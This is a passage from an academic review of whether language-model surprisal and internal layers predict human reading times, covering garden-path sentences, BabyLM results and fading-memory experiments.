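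There are two reasons for caution about the n-gram account. First, Michaelov and Levy compared raw correlations, without controlling for word length or frequency. Unigram surprisal is a measure of word frequency, so a model whose predictions stay close to it will correlate with reading times because of frequency, an effect that studies of surprisal normally try to remove. Second, Bu and colleagues' short windows did worse than ordinary attention in an analysis that controlled for length and frequency. They should have done well if very local statistics were all that mattered.

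Michaelov and Levy's account is about how long people look at words in ordinary prose. They do not claim to explain all effects of context, and they note that better models do predict some brain responses to words more accurately.

### The test in Chinese

Zhu and colleagues tested the n-gram account on Chinese. They trained five models, ranging from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens and saved each one at 40 points during training. The table shows the fit to total reading time late in training. The numbers depend on the size of the dataset, so they can be compared only within a row.

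| Dataset | Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP | News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO | Encyclopedic texts | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest models fitted reading times worse than medium-sized ones on the news reports and far worse on the encyclopedic texts, much as in English. But on the novel, larger models fitted better.

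The n-gram account had the same mixed success. For the news reports and mostly for the encyclopedic texts, models fitted better when their surprisal was closer to trigram surprisal. For the novel, they generally fitted worse. The largest model's correlation with trigram surprisal dropped by .19 on both the novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell by only 3% from its peak on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports. Moving away from n-gram statistics is therefore not enough to make a model fit worse.

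Genre alone is unlikely to explain why GECO-CN is an exception. Zhu and colleagues suggest that genre could matter because GECO-CN is their only narrative text, but it is a Chinese translation of the Agatha Christie novel in the English GECO, where Michaelov and Levy did find the n-gram pattern. The source of the Chinese n-gram counts may also contribute, because they came from Wikipedia, which is much more like the encyclopedic texts than like a novel. Until someone repeats the test with better-matched counts, the n-gram account describes most of the data well but is not a general law.

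### What the fit of simple counts means

Michaelov and Levy report that surprisal from a bigram table correlates with reading times almost as well as a neural model's does at its best, even though the table has no grammar, no access to meaning and no memory beyond the previous word. They suggest that the neural model's small advantage may come from better estimates for rare sequences, or from some sensitivity to words with related meanings.

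This is a serious problem for premise 4. A bigram table can't understand a sentence, so its procedure differs from a competent reader's, but its predictions match human reading times. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, the chance that a different procedure would match the data is then closer to .8 than to .1, so a match should barely change anyone's mind.

People may use something like bigram statistics to time their eye movements, in which case a model with similar predictions shares that part of the process. But that part is shallow, so sharing it would not be evidence that the model understands text as people do. A larger model's poorer fit would also not be evidence that its deeper processing is less human, because reading times contain little information about deeper processing.

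### Are large models human-like on the inside?

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply to the reversal in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. They argue that researchers have looked only at a model's final predictions and missed predictions inside the model that match human reading times better.

The logit lens applies a model's final step, which produces word probabilities, to an earlier layer's output. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction, because earlier layers may encode information in a different format.

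Kuribayashi and colleagues used these methods on 21 models and 15 sets of human data. The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood with the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000. In the maze task, people choose between two possible next words, which takes longer than ordinary reading and relies more on context.

| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
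| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Gaze duration, Dundee | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

For ordinary reading times, the last layers fitted worst. At each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted as well as smaller ones or better, but they still fitted worse on the maze task in Natural Stories and in several of the 13 languages in a follow-up test.

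This shows that large models contain information that predicts reading times well, but it is much weaker evidence that they read like people. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles bigram surprisal, and that the resemblance fades steadily with depth. They describe the result as a smaller, more human-like model nested inside the large one. In effect, the layers that fit reading times best are those that behave most like simple counts of word pairs, so the reply has the same problem with premise 4.

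Premise 1 is also in doubt. The model does not output the early prediction and keeps revising it in later layers. The lens shows that the information is available early on, but not that the model uses it as a prediction.

### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Kuribayashi and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same data they scored it on. This favours large models, which have more layers to choose from. If all layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 12 independent layers would score 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Real layers are not independent, so the true advantage is probably smaller. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because in many of the large models most internal layers beat the best final-layer score in their family. But chance could explain some of the upward trend with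 size.

Riccio and Maturo avoided this problem by choosing the best layer on one part of the data and testing it on another. They then asked whether it also matters when a model settles on its prediction. They call their measure resolution depth. If s₀ is a word's surprisal before the first layer and sᵢ its surprisal after layer i of L layers, then

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, where vᵢ = (i − ½) / L

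D is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, from 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top. Suppose a model has four layers and two words both start at 12 bits and end at 2:

| Word | Surprisal from start to end | Changes | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled early | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2 | 6, 2, 1, 1 | .30 |
| Settled late | 12, 11, 10, 8, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 6 | .70 |

Surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for two equally predictable words, other things being equal. Riccio and Maturo found that people spent slightly longer on words that the model settled on late in its processing, and on the words after them. The words it settled on late tended to be short and common, such as "and" or "in" at the start of a phrase.

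The effect of resolution depth disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, and it did not appear in untrained networks. This is some of the better evidence that the course of a model's internal processing is related to human reading. But the effect is very small. Adding resolution depth improved the fit by 0.26 millinats per word, about 2% of what surprisal adds for the current and previous words together. The gain came almost entirely from OneStop for GPT-2, and mostly from Natural Stories for Pythia. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was 0.07, and the true average could easily be zero.

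Even a larger effect would have two possible explanations. People's expectations may lie somewhere between the model's early and late predictions, in which case resolution depth just improves the estimate of a word's probability. Alternatively, some predictions may take more work for both people and models to reach. Only the second explanation would be much evidence of a shared procedure.

### Predicting reading times from whole layers

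Surprisal reduces everything in a layer to one number. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) instead used a regression to predict reading times from the whole vector in each layer. Their main model, mGPT, has 24 layers with vectors of 2,048 numbers.

In English, vectors from early layers predicted early reading measures better than surprisal. For first fixations in Provo, the best layer reduced the squared error by 17.9, compared with 2.3 for surprisal. For total reading time in Provo, surprisal did better, reducing the error by 291, compared with 198 for the best layer. The best predictor also varied across English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish.

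The match between vectors from early layers and early reading measures seems to support Kuribayashi and colleagues. But the surprisal that Tsipidi and colleagues calculated from mGPT's layers mostly showed the opposite pattern and did best near the top. Which layers look most human-like therefore depends on whether vectors or surprisal are used, even within the same model. Tsipidi and colleagues also identified the best layer for each measure after seeing all the results.

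A more basic problem is that a regression with thousands of predictors can fit reading times well without using anything the model has learned. Even a network with random weights gives "the" and "presided" different vectors, and a regression can use these to learn that people read "the" quickly and "presided" slowly. Riccio and Maturo cite a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in which vectors from untrained networks achieved much of the fit of vectors from trained networks of the same size. The study also found that larger models fit better mostly because their vectors had more entries.

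Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design. Tsipidi and colleagues did not have the computing power for this. Instead, they shuffled the reading times between words, which shows that the fit is not pure chance. But shuffling also breaks the link between reading times and word identity, so it cannot show whether training contributed anything beyond telling the words apart.

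### A quantity or a process?

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this line of research has moved away from explanation. Hale's parser was a proposal about how people process sentences, but researchers now often take surprisal from whichever language model fits best and treat different models as interchangeable sources of the same quantity. A good fit does not explain how people arrive at their expectations.

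Defenders see it as a strength that the theory doesn't depend on any particular process. Under Levy's argument, the predicted processing difficulty is the same whether the reader's interpretations are grammatical trees or something else, so researchers can test the theory without first establishing how people represent sentences.

Both sides have a point because they are making different claims. Surprisal theory can be right about how much effort a word takes without explaining the process behind it, and evidence from many languages supports it for ordinary text. But because it doesn't specify a process, it is unsuitable for premise 4. Any two systems that assign the same probabilities would fit reading times equally well, even if they processed the text differently.

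To tell such systems apart, an experiment would have to hold a word's probability constant and vary something else, just as reversing a list distinguishes two sorting programs that return the same result. Riccio and Maturo suggest varying how much computation the prediction needs. If people slowed down on words whose prediction needed more computation, surprisal could not explain the slowdown, and how a model reaches its predictions would start to matter.

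## Where the match fails: misleading sentences and rereading

Readers of ordinary prose rarely have to give up an interpretation, so a model can fit their reading times without matching how they revise one. Garden-path sentences require this revision because a later word rules out the interpretation that readers are likely to form from the opening. These sentences test premise 3, that reading times reflect comprehension, and premise 5, which requires agreement on ordinary text to carry over to unusual text.

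### One sentence, word by word

"The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" is grammatical, though most people have to reread it to see why. It means that someone fed the girl the lamb, and she stayed calm. The control sentence adds "who was" before "fed", which removes the ambiguity.

| Word | Without "who was" | With "who was" |
|---|---|---|
| fed | The girl seems to be giving food to someone. | Someone gave the girl food. |
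| the lamb | The lamb seems to be the animal she fed. | The lamb is her meal. |
| remained | The sentence already seems to have its main verb, so the first interpretation must be wrong. | The main verb arrives, as expected. |
| relatively calm | The reader may still be working out who ate what. | The sentence continues normally. |

"Remained" is the critical word. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on it, or on the words just after it, compared with the same words in the control. Because the words are the same, their length and frequency cannot explain the difference, which satisfies premise 2.

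Surprisal theory does predict a delay here. After "The girl fed the lamb", another verb is improbable, so "remained" has a higher surprisal than in the control. The dispute is over the size of the delay.

### Two thousand readers with a button

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, timed 2,000 people in a self-paced reading experiment. Each person read only four sentences of each type, mixed with many others, so that they wouldn't get used to the misleading structures. The researchers used 40 ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then applied that estimate to the difficult sentences. If surprisal explains all of the difficulty, the estimate should also predict how much longer the difficult sentences take to read.

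The delay was largest on the word after "remained". People took 202 milliseconds longer on it than in the control, while GPT-2's surprisal predicted a delay of 7. Two other types of sentence gave smaller delays:

- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", which a comma after "attacked" would make clear, cost readers 150 milliseconds.
- "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm", which needs a "that" after "found", cost them 64 milliseconds, about ten times the prediction.

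The models predicted similar delays for all three types, so they also missed the order of difficulty.

Many readers never reached the right interpretation. After the first type of sentence, readers correctly answered only 44% of questions like "Did the girl feed the lamb?" This complicates premise 3, because a long reading time can show that a reader noticed a problem but not that they solved it.

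Button presses also can't show how much of the extra 202 milliseconds people spent recognising the word, noticing the problem or trying to fix it.

### Going forward and going back

In August 2026, Timkey and colleagues published an eye-tracking version of the experiment with the same sentences and 368 readers. They calculated 409 sets of surprisal values. The models included GPT-2, Mamba, Pythia at different stages of training, older recurrent networks, and networks that build an explicit grammatical structure as they read. For each set, the researchers did the following:

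1. They fitted a regression to the reading data for 40 ordinary sentences, with surprisal and each word's length, frequency and position as predictors.
2. They used this regression to predict reading behaviour on the difficult sentences and their controls, without fitting it again.
3. They subtracted the prediction for the control from the prediction for the difficult sentence, and compared the result with the same difference in people.

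Forward reading time is the time spent on a word before the eyes move right. When the eyes jumped back instead, the researchers measured go-past time, which includes the time spent rereading. The table shows averages over the three types of garden-path sentence.

| Measure | Word | Increase in people | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Critical word | 17 ms | 12 ms |
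| Forward reading time | Next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of regressions | Critical word | 92% | 8% |
| Rate of regressions | Next word | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past time after a regression | Critical word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Go-past time after a regression | Next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Both forward-reading predictions came from GPT-2 and are fairly good, but the predictions for rereading are far too small. The 584 milliseconds applies only when readers went back, so it is not the average time such a sentence adds.

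The small size of the effects does not fully explain the good match in forward reading, because models often predicted a larger effect there than in rereading, while people showed the opposite. But the match is loose. The human effect at the critical word could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 milliseconds, so quite different predictions would also have fitted. GPT-2 also underestimated one forward-reading effect. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", people slowed by 33 milliseconds on the word after "remained", and GPT-2 predicted 11. The data were too noisy to check whether the models correctly predicted which individual sentences were harder.

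### How surprising would the word have to be?

Perhaps the models simply underestimate how surprising the critical word is to people. Timkey and colleagues calculated how large the error would have to be. They assumed that each bit of surprisal adds 12.4 milliseconds to go-past time, which is the top of the plausible range for the model with the largest effect. They then took a low estimate of the human effect on the next word, 419 milliseconds:

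419 / 12.4 ≈ 34 bits

A difference of 34 bits means that a word would have to be 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in the control. The highest surprisal that this model gave to any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits. Even if a word were certain in the control and had a surprisal of 25 bits in the garden-path sentence, the predicted delay would be only

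25 × 12.4 = 310 ms

The researchers elsewhere put the low end of the human effect at 441 milliseconds, which would need about 36 bits.

This calculation assumes that every bit adds the same amount of time. If very surprising words slow readers disproportionately, a curve might fit where a straight line does not. To test this, Timkey and colleagues compared words with similar surprisal in the two kinds of sentence. When GPT-2 assigned a word 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, go-past time on the next word averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. No monotonic function (one that never falls as surprisal rises) can fit both figures. A curve steep enough for the garden-path sentences would predict far too much rereading in the ordinary ones. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the gap.

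This comparison is roughly like reversing the list for the sorting programs. It keeps surprisal nearly constant but varies whether the reader has to revise an interpretation, and reading times change a great deal.

Larger models and those trained on more text matched people less well, because they predicted smaller garden-path effects. Models that randomly forget some earlier words did about as badly as the others, as did networks that build grammatical structures. Timkey and colleagues doubt that surprisal from a model's early layers would close the gap, because it mainly improves the fit to early reading measures.

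### Repair, or too many interpretations at once?

One explanation is that people first take the sentence to mean that the girl fed the lamb, find that "remained" doesn't fit, and then reinterpret the sentence. Psycholinguists call this reanalysis, and it would take time beyond the extra time needed to read an improbable word.

Timkey and colleagues cite some independent support from a study that recorded eye movements and brain activity together. Odd words at the end of a sentence always produced a brain response called the N400. When readers went back, the odd words also produced a large P600, a later response that other researchers have linked to detecting errors or to difficulty fitting a word into the sentence. This suggests rereading involves some extra processing.

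The rival explanation is that surprisal theory is right and the mismatch comes from the models. A model may keep several interpretations of a sentence open at once, while a person keeps only one or two. Oh and Linzen mention this possibility in arguing that models have superhuman memory. The word "remained" would have much higher surprisal for a reader who had already dropped the right interpretation than for a model that still had it available.

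Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested this explanation in May 2026, in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* They used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words and grammatical structure together. The researcher can set how many possible structures, or parses, such a model keeps after each word. The probability of the next word is an average over those parses:

P(word) = Σ P(word | parse) × P(parse)

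In an invented example, the model gives a probability of 15/16 to the parse in which the girl feeds the lamb and 1/16 to the one in which she eats it. "Remained" has a probability of 1/8,192 under the first parse and 1/64 under the second.

| Parses kept | Probability of "remained" | Surprisal | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15/16 × 1/8,192 + 1/16 × 1/64 ≈ .0011 | 9.8 bits | 3.8 bits |
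| Only the wrong one | 1/8,192 | 13 bits | 7 bits |
| Only the right one (control) | 1/64 | 6 bits | 0 bits |

Dropping the right parse makes the word more surprising. But at 2 milliseconds per bit, a rough figure for the button-press data, the predicted delay rises only from about 8 milliseconds to 14, compared with a human delay of 202 milliseconds.

The actual results were similar. The researchers trained 20 models and tried 12 limits on the number of parses kept, from 1 to 1,000. The predicted effects were generally largest when the models kept between 2 and 10 parses. With just one, the parses were so poor that "remained" was a bad continuation in the control too, so the effect shrank. Even when the researchers removed every parse consistent with the right interpretation, the predicted delays were still far too small.

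Even under an interpretation that makes "remained" ungrammatical, the models give the word too high a probability, so the number of parses is not the main problem. The limits that produced the largest garden-path effects also gave a worse fit on ordinary sentences than looser limits did, so no single fixed limit would suit both kinds of sentence.

This is good evidence against one version of the memory explanation, but it is not direct evidence that people reanalyse sentences. Human expectations could also differ from a model's in some other way.

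### Training a model on the delays

The strongest evidence for that last possibility comes from Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. Other researchers had tested existing models, but Yoshida and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a model whose surprisal predicts the delays.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the button-press times that Huang and colleagues had collected, changing its word probabilities so that the predicted times moved closer to the human ones. They then tested it on new garden-path sentences with different ambiguous verbs, critical words and following words. The table shows how much of the human delay the smallest GPT-2 predicted on the word after the critical one.

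| Type of sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained ... | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained ... | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained ... | 15% | 73% |

The trained model also got the order of difficulty right, and it fitted reading times in three collections of ordinary text better than before. It became somewhat worse at predicting text, and its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80. Training only on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained ..." raised the predicted delay for "The girl found the lamb remained ..." from about 10 to 52 milliseconds, so the model had learned something more general than one sentence pattern.

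This result weakens the argument that surprisal theory fails because existing models fail. But Yoshida and colleagues point out that if researchers may adjust a model's probabilities until they match the reading times, it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory. They suggest restricting how researchers may obtain the probabilities, for example by training models on no more text than a person could have read.

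The result is weak evidence of a human-like procedure. The trained GPT-2 still processes each word once, in the same number of steps, and never goes back to repair anything. If people do reanalyse these sentences, a model can nearly match their delays without reanalysing, which is another problem for premise 4.

This approach would probably have more trouble with eye-tracking data. A word has a single surprisal, whether the reader then moves forward or back. In the ordinary sentences of the eye-tracking study, each bit of surprisal added about as much to forward reading time as to go-past time after a regression. A surprisal high enough to predict 584 milliseconds of extra go-past time would therefore also predict a delay of several hundred milliseconds in forward reading, where people slowed by only 16 milliseconds. Button-press times don't show this conflict because they don't separate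 the two cases.

### Repeated passages and reading for an answer

Models also diverge from readers on ordinary text when reading conditions change. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used the OneStop recordings, in which half of the readers saw the question before each paragraph. Each person read ten articles and then reread two of them.

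The researchers first calculated surprisal as if every paragraph were new and had no question attached. These values predicted reading times in all conditions, though less well for repeated reading and for reading with a question. The researchers then gave the model the same information the reader had, which should have improved the predictions.

For repeated reading, the model received the paragraph twice. Surprisal on the second copy fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times. A transformer can reproduce the next word from the first copy, but people don't remember a paragraph word for word, and they still tended to slow down at words that would be surprising on a first reading. Models with up to 70 billion parameters gave similar results. In the main test, the second copy came straight after the first, while people had read other paragraphs in between. A further test that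 included those paragraphs gave similar results.

Adding the question did not improve the fit either. Gruteke Klein and colleagues suggest that current models may represent the task or the earlier text badly, which better designs could fix, or that some influences on reading time may not work through surprisal at all. The second explanation seems likely for questions, because a reader may skim a sentence that is irrelevant to the answer even if its words are hard to predict.

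### Embedded clauses and agreement errors

When people press a button to reveal each word, they take longer to read "followed" in "the bus driver who the kids followed" than in "the bus driver who followed the kids". Memory-based theories attribute this to the distance between "followed" and "the bus driver", which the reader has to connect. Surprisal theory tends to predict the opposite, because a verb is very likely after "who the kids".

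Yoshida and colleagues also tried their training method on this contrast. They left out the surprisal of earlier words so that the delay could not be attributed to spillover. The best model captured only 22% of the delay, and the training usually made the fit to ordinary text worse. Their method therefore cannot produce every pattern of reading times, at least with this amount of data.

As with garden-path sentences, the predictions for these clauses were close for forward reading but far too low for regressions. Forward reading of "the" was 17 milliseconds slower in the harder version, close to GPT-2's prediction of 14. Regressions from "kids" rose by 154%, while the largest predicted rise was 24%.

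A worse memory does help with sentences that have one such clause inside another, like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog. Oh and Linzen cite a study in which a model's predictions came closer to people's reading times when the model was less able to use common words from earlier in the sentence. The eye-tracking study included models of this kind, but they did not solve the garden-path problem. The two failures therefore probably have different causes.

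Agreement errors differ from garden-path sentences because the reader has no correct structure to find. Huang and colleagues used sentences such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately". People slowed by 57 milliseconds on the word after the wrong verb, about seven times the prediction. They slowed much more, by 150 or 202 milliseconds, on the harder garden-path sentences, even though those are grammatical. If only improbability mattered, an ungrammatical verb should slow readers at least as much. Reanalysis could explain the difference, since people may take the wrong verb for a typing error and read on without reanalysing the sentence.

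People also miss some agreement errors. They may accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" is singular and is next to the verb. Oh and Linzen report that transformers make this mistake much less often than people. A model can therefore respond less strongly than people to an improbable verb and still be better at grammar.

### What the forward-reading match supports

The match in forward reading is better evidence than a match on ordinary prose, because simple word counts cannot produce it. In both versions of the sentence about the girl, "remained" follows "the lamb", so a bigram or trigram table would give it the same surprisal and predict no delay. To predict the 12-millisecond delay, a model has to use the words "who was" from further back. GPT-2's expectations therefore depend on more than the last few words, and they seem to resemble people's even in some rare constructions.

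This excludes the simplest rival procedures but few others. Several kinds of model, some with quite different designs, predicted the forward-reading effects about as well as GPT-2 did. The result is evidence that people and models make similar predictions, but it provides little evidence of how either makes them.

It is also unclear to what extent forward reading time reflects comprehension. Timkey and colleagues describe two possibilities. It may reflect only how long people take to recognise a word, with comprehension affecting eye movements only when it fails. Or it may also include the time people take to fit the word into the sentence, even when they succeed. If the first possibility is right, models match people at a stage before most of the understanding happens, and premise 3 fails for the measure on which the models do best. Comparing readers' answers could help. If people who read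 straight past "remained" usually thought that the girl had fed the lamb, their normal-looking reading times would be poor evidence that they had understood the sentence.

The US National Science Foundation, which partly funded the eye-tracking study, describes a practical risk of the gap in *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*. Developers can use one AI system to simulate a person following another system's instructions. If the simulated person is not confused where a real one would be, the developers may not notice that an instruction leaves unclear, for example, whether to drill before or after finding the stud in a wall. However, the experiments tested surprisal, and a model might still find the ambiguity if asked to look for unclear instructions.

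## Does agreement with readers predict generalization and robustness?

A model that closely fits reading times on ordinary text may not do so on garden-path sentences. Premise 5 could still be true in a more practical sense if models that fit reading times better also performed better on new tasks or altered text. Reading data would then be an easy way to pick good models.

A model generalizes like a human if it draws the same conclusions as people about new constructions and makes the same errors. It is robust if its behaviour stays stable when the text changes in ways that should not matter, such as a typing error or an irrelevant phrase.

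A model can match human readers without being robust, and vice versa. A model that copied people's mistake of accepting "The keys on the table is rusty" would be human-like but not robust, since adding "on the table" should not change which verb is right. A program that always applied the rule for subject-verb agreement would be robust but not human-like. Most of the tests below count only correct answers, so they measure how well a model has learned English, not whether it makes the same errors as people.

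### Grammar tests and reading-time fit

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*. They trained over two dozen models on up to 42 million tokens of news text. The models were LSTMs, recurrent neural network grammars, transformers with GPT-2's design, and 5-gram models, which are based on word counts.

The researchers gave each model 34 grammar tests of 20 to 30 items. In one test, a model had to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the reverse when the sentence began with "The key". It had to get both right to pass the item, so a general preference for plural verbs would not help. A model that guessed would score about .25 across all the tests.

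They then measured how well each model fit gaze durations from Dundee and self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and from passages of the Brown corpus. A model that predicts text well might do well on both grammar and reading, so they tested whether the grammar score helped predict the fit after controlling for perplexity. It did not on any of the three datasets (p > .26).

A model that fits reading times better doesn't always generalize better. On Dundee, the 5-gram models trained on the two smallest collections of text had about twice the perplexity of the neural models, but fitted gaze durations better on average. The recurrent neural network grammars did well on the grammar tests, but given their perplexity, they fitted reading times less well than the transformers and the 5-gram models.

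Even the bigram table that did so well in Michaelov and Levy's work would predict the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" from "cabinet" alone, so it would tend to predict "is" instead of "are".

A study of about 25 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about .5 or higher, so this one could have missed a moderate relationship. Controlling for perplexity may also hide a real contribution from grammar. If knowing grammar helps a model predict words, and better predictions improve its fit to reading times, the analysis attributes grammar's contribution to perplexity.

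### The relationship depends on which models are compared

All of these models were small. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bigger is not always better* that the link between better prediction and better reading-time fit reverses in larger models, so a correlation between fit and ability can be positive or negative. Suppose five models, from smallest to largest, score 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90 on a grammar test, and their reading-time fits are 5, 8, 10, 7 and 4. The rank correlation is 1 for the three smallest models, −1 for the three largest and −.3 for all five. A researcher who tested only the three smallest might conclude that better reading-time fit indicates better grammar, and would then choose the model with the lowest grammar score among the three largest.

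### Different winners in the 2025 BabyLM challenge

The small amount of training text allowed in the BabyLM competition keeps its entries in the range where fit and ability might rise together. In 2025 the competition began to give separate awards for performance on language tasks and for human-likeness. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these scores for the winners in the text-only tracks:

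| Track | Winning system | Won for | Human-likeness | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million words | CLASS-IT | Human-likeness | 20.4 | 52.9 |
| Up to 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | Language tasks | 12.6 | 58.4 |
| Up to 10 million words | MoEP | Human-likeness | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| Up to 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Language tasks | 8.4 | 58.3 |
| Feedback from a larger model | BLM | Both | 20.8 | 54.4 |

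Two of the three tracks had different winners for the two awards, but this compares only the top entries. Across all entries, the organisers found a positive correlation between human-likeness and language-task scores in every track except the 10-million-word one. Even in that track, a close relative of AMLM-Hard-Decay did well on both, scoring 26.7 for human-likeness and 58.0 on language tasks.

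These figures do not isolate reading, because the human-likeness score also covers how closely a model matches children in the order it learns words, and how it inflects invented words. MoEP owed much of its success to the word-learning part. The invented words are a good test of human-like generalization. Given a made-up verb such as "veed", people differ over whether its past tense should be "veeded", "ved" or "vode", and a model scores well if its probabilities follow their preferences. A correlation between human-likeness and performance on language tasks could therefore come from this part alone, rather than from reading times.

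Grammar scores and agreement with human readers differ more clearly in how they change during training. As models saw more text, their scores on BLiMP, a large set of grammar tests, improved steadily, but their agreement with readers had no strong relationship with the amount of text.

GPT-BERT, one of the baseline systems, can predict words either by filling in a hidden word or by continuing from left to right, and the organisers scored each trained network both ways. Switching to left-to-right prediction raised human-likeness in five of the six networks and lowered the language-task score in all six. For one network in the 100-million-word track, human-likeness rose from 18.5 to 23.8 and the task score fell from 63.0 to 57.8. Part of the apparent difference between human-like and capable models may therefore come from how researchers obtain the predictions.

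### Reading scores in 2026

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the official tests for the 2026 challenge count only reading and age of acquisition (the order in which a model learns words) as human-likeness. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the two scores separately for ten entries in the 10-million-word track, as shown on the public leaderboard on 8 September.

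The reading score is the share of the remaining variation in reading times that a model's surprisal explains:

score = 100 × (R₁² − R₀²) / (1 − R₀²)

R₀² is the share of variation that word length, frequency and other controls explain, and R₁² is the share explained once surprisal is added. If the controls explain 20% and surprisal raises this to 24%, the score is 100 × .04 / .80 = 5. The ten entries scored between 1.84 and 8.20.

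The best entry for reading had the second-best average over the seven language tasks, and the entry with the best average came third for reading. The rank correlation between the reading score and this average was .41. The individual tasks gave very different results:

| Task | What it tests | Rank correlation with reading score |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | .43 |
| Entity Tracking | Where an object is after several moves | .26 |
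| GlobalPIQA | Everyday physical actions | .16 |
| GLUE | Language understanding after fine-tuning | .05 |
| BLiMP Supplement | Further grammar, questions and reference | −.11 |
| COMPS | Whether new concepts inherit the right properties | −.45 |
| EWoK | Basic world knowledge | −.68 |

The two entries that fitted reading times best scored 49.8 and 50.0 on EWoK, about what a model would get by guessing. The entry with the worst reading score had the best result on the BLiMP Supplement and the fourth-best on BLiMP.

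Ten entries from only seven teams are too few for any of these correlations to be strong evidence. Even if reading were unrelated to all seven tasks, there would be roughly a one in five chance of a correlation as strong as the −.68 on at least one of them. The selection of entries also biases the correlations downwards. Yang and colleagues chose their own two models and the eight other entries with the highest overall scores, so an entry with a poor reading score had to do well elsewhere to be included.

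A combined human-likeness score can also mislead. The entry BabySteps had the third-best reading score, 7.67, but the worst combined score, because its age-of-acquisition score was −15.10.

### Giving a model a fading memory

Comparing finished models can't show whether making a model more human-like would improve its generalization. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested this in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* by training pairs of small GPT-2-style transformers with the same starting parameters and the same text in the same order. The only difference was that one model in each pair had a memory that faded with distance.

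To make memory fade, they multiplied each attention weight by a retention value B. For a token d positions back,

B(d) = 1 if d < E, and otherwise B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα))

Here n is the length of the context, E is the size of a buffer in which memory stays perfect, α sets how strongly memory fades and e is about 2.718. With α = 2, a buffer of 10 tokens and a hypothetical context of 110 tokens, a token 9 positions back keeps its full weight. The weight falls to 57% at 10 positions back, 35% at 19 and 12% at 59.

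Without the buffer, fading memory made the models slightly worse at predicting text, and they produced many spelling errors, probably because they were losing track of the earlier parts of a word. Thamma and Heilbron then added the buffer, on the grounds that people also retain the last few words almost perfectly. With a buffer of 10 tokens, perplexity fell by about 1.3% for models trained on 10 million words and 2% for those trained on 100 million. Grammar improved too, but the fit to reading times got worse:

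| Change caused by fading memory | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP accuracy | +1.04 points | +2.30 points |
| Fit to self-paced reading, Natural Stories (log-likelihood) | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to gaze duration, Dundee (log-likelihood) | −17 | −18 |

All these differences were statistically significant across ten pairs of models. The grammar gains included subject–verb agreement, which usually depends on words that are close together. No area of grammar got significantly worse.

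The usual explanations for why better models fit reading times worse do not apply well here. The models were trained on no more text than a child reads, so their exposure to text was not superhuman. The fit got worse mainly on rare words, as it does in very large models. But large models underestimate reading times for rare words, and Thamma and Heilbron did not find this in their models.

The effects on learning are small, and the fading is a crude imitation of human forgetting, which depends on what the words mean as well as how far back they are. Other researchers have improved reading-time fit with different kinds of recency bias, so the loss of fit may be specific to this design. Still, the study is a clear counterexample to the idea that reading-time fit tracks generalization, because in both training conditions the model that fit reading times better was worse at grammar.

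### Reading scores and abilities can change separately

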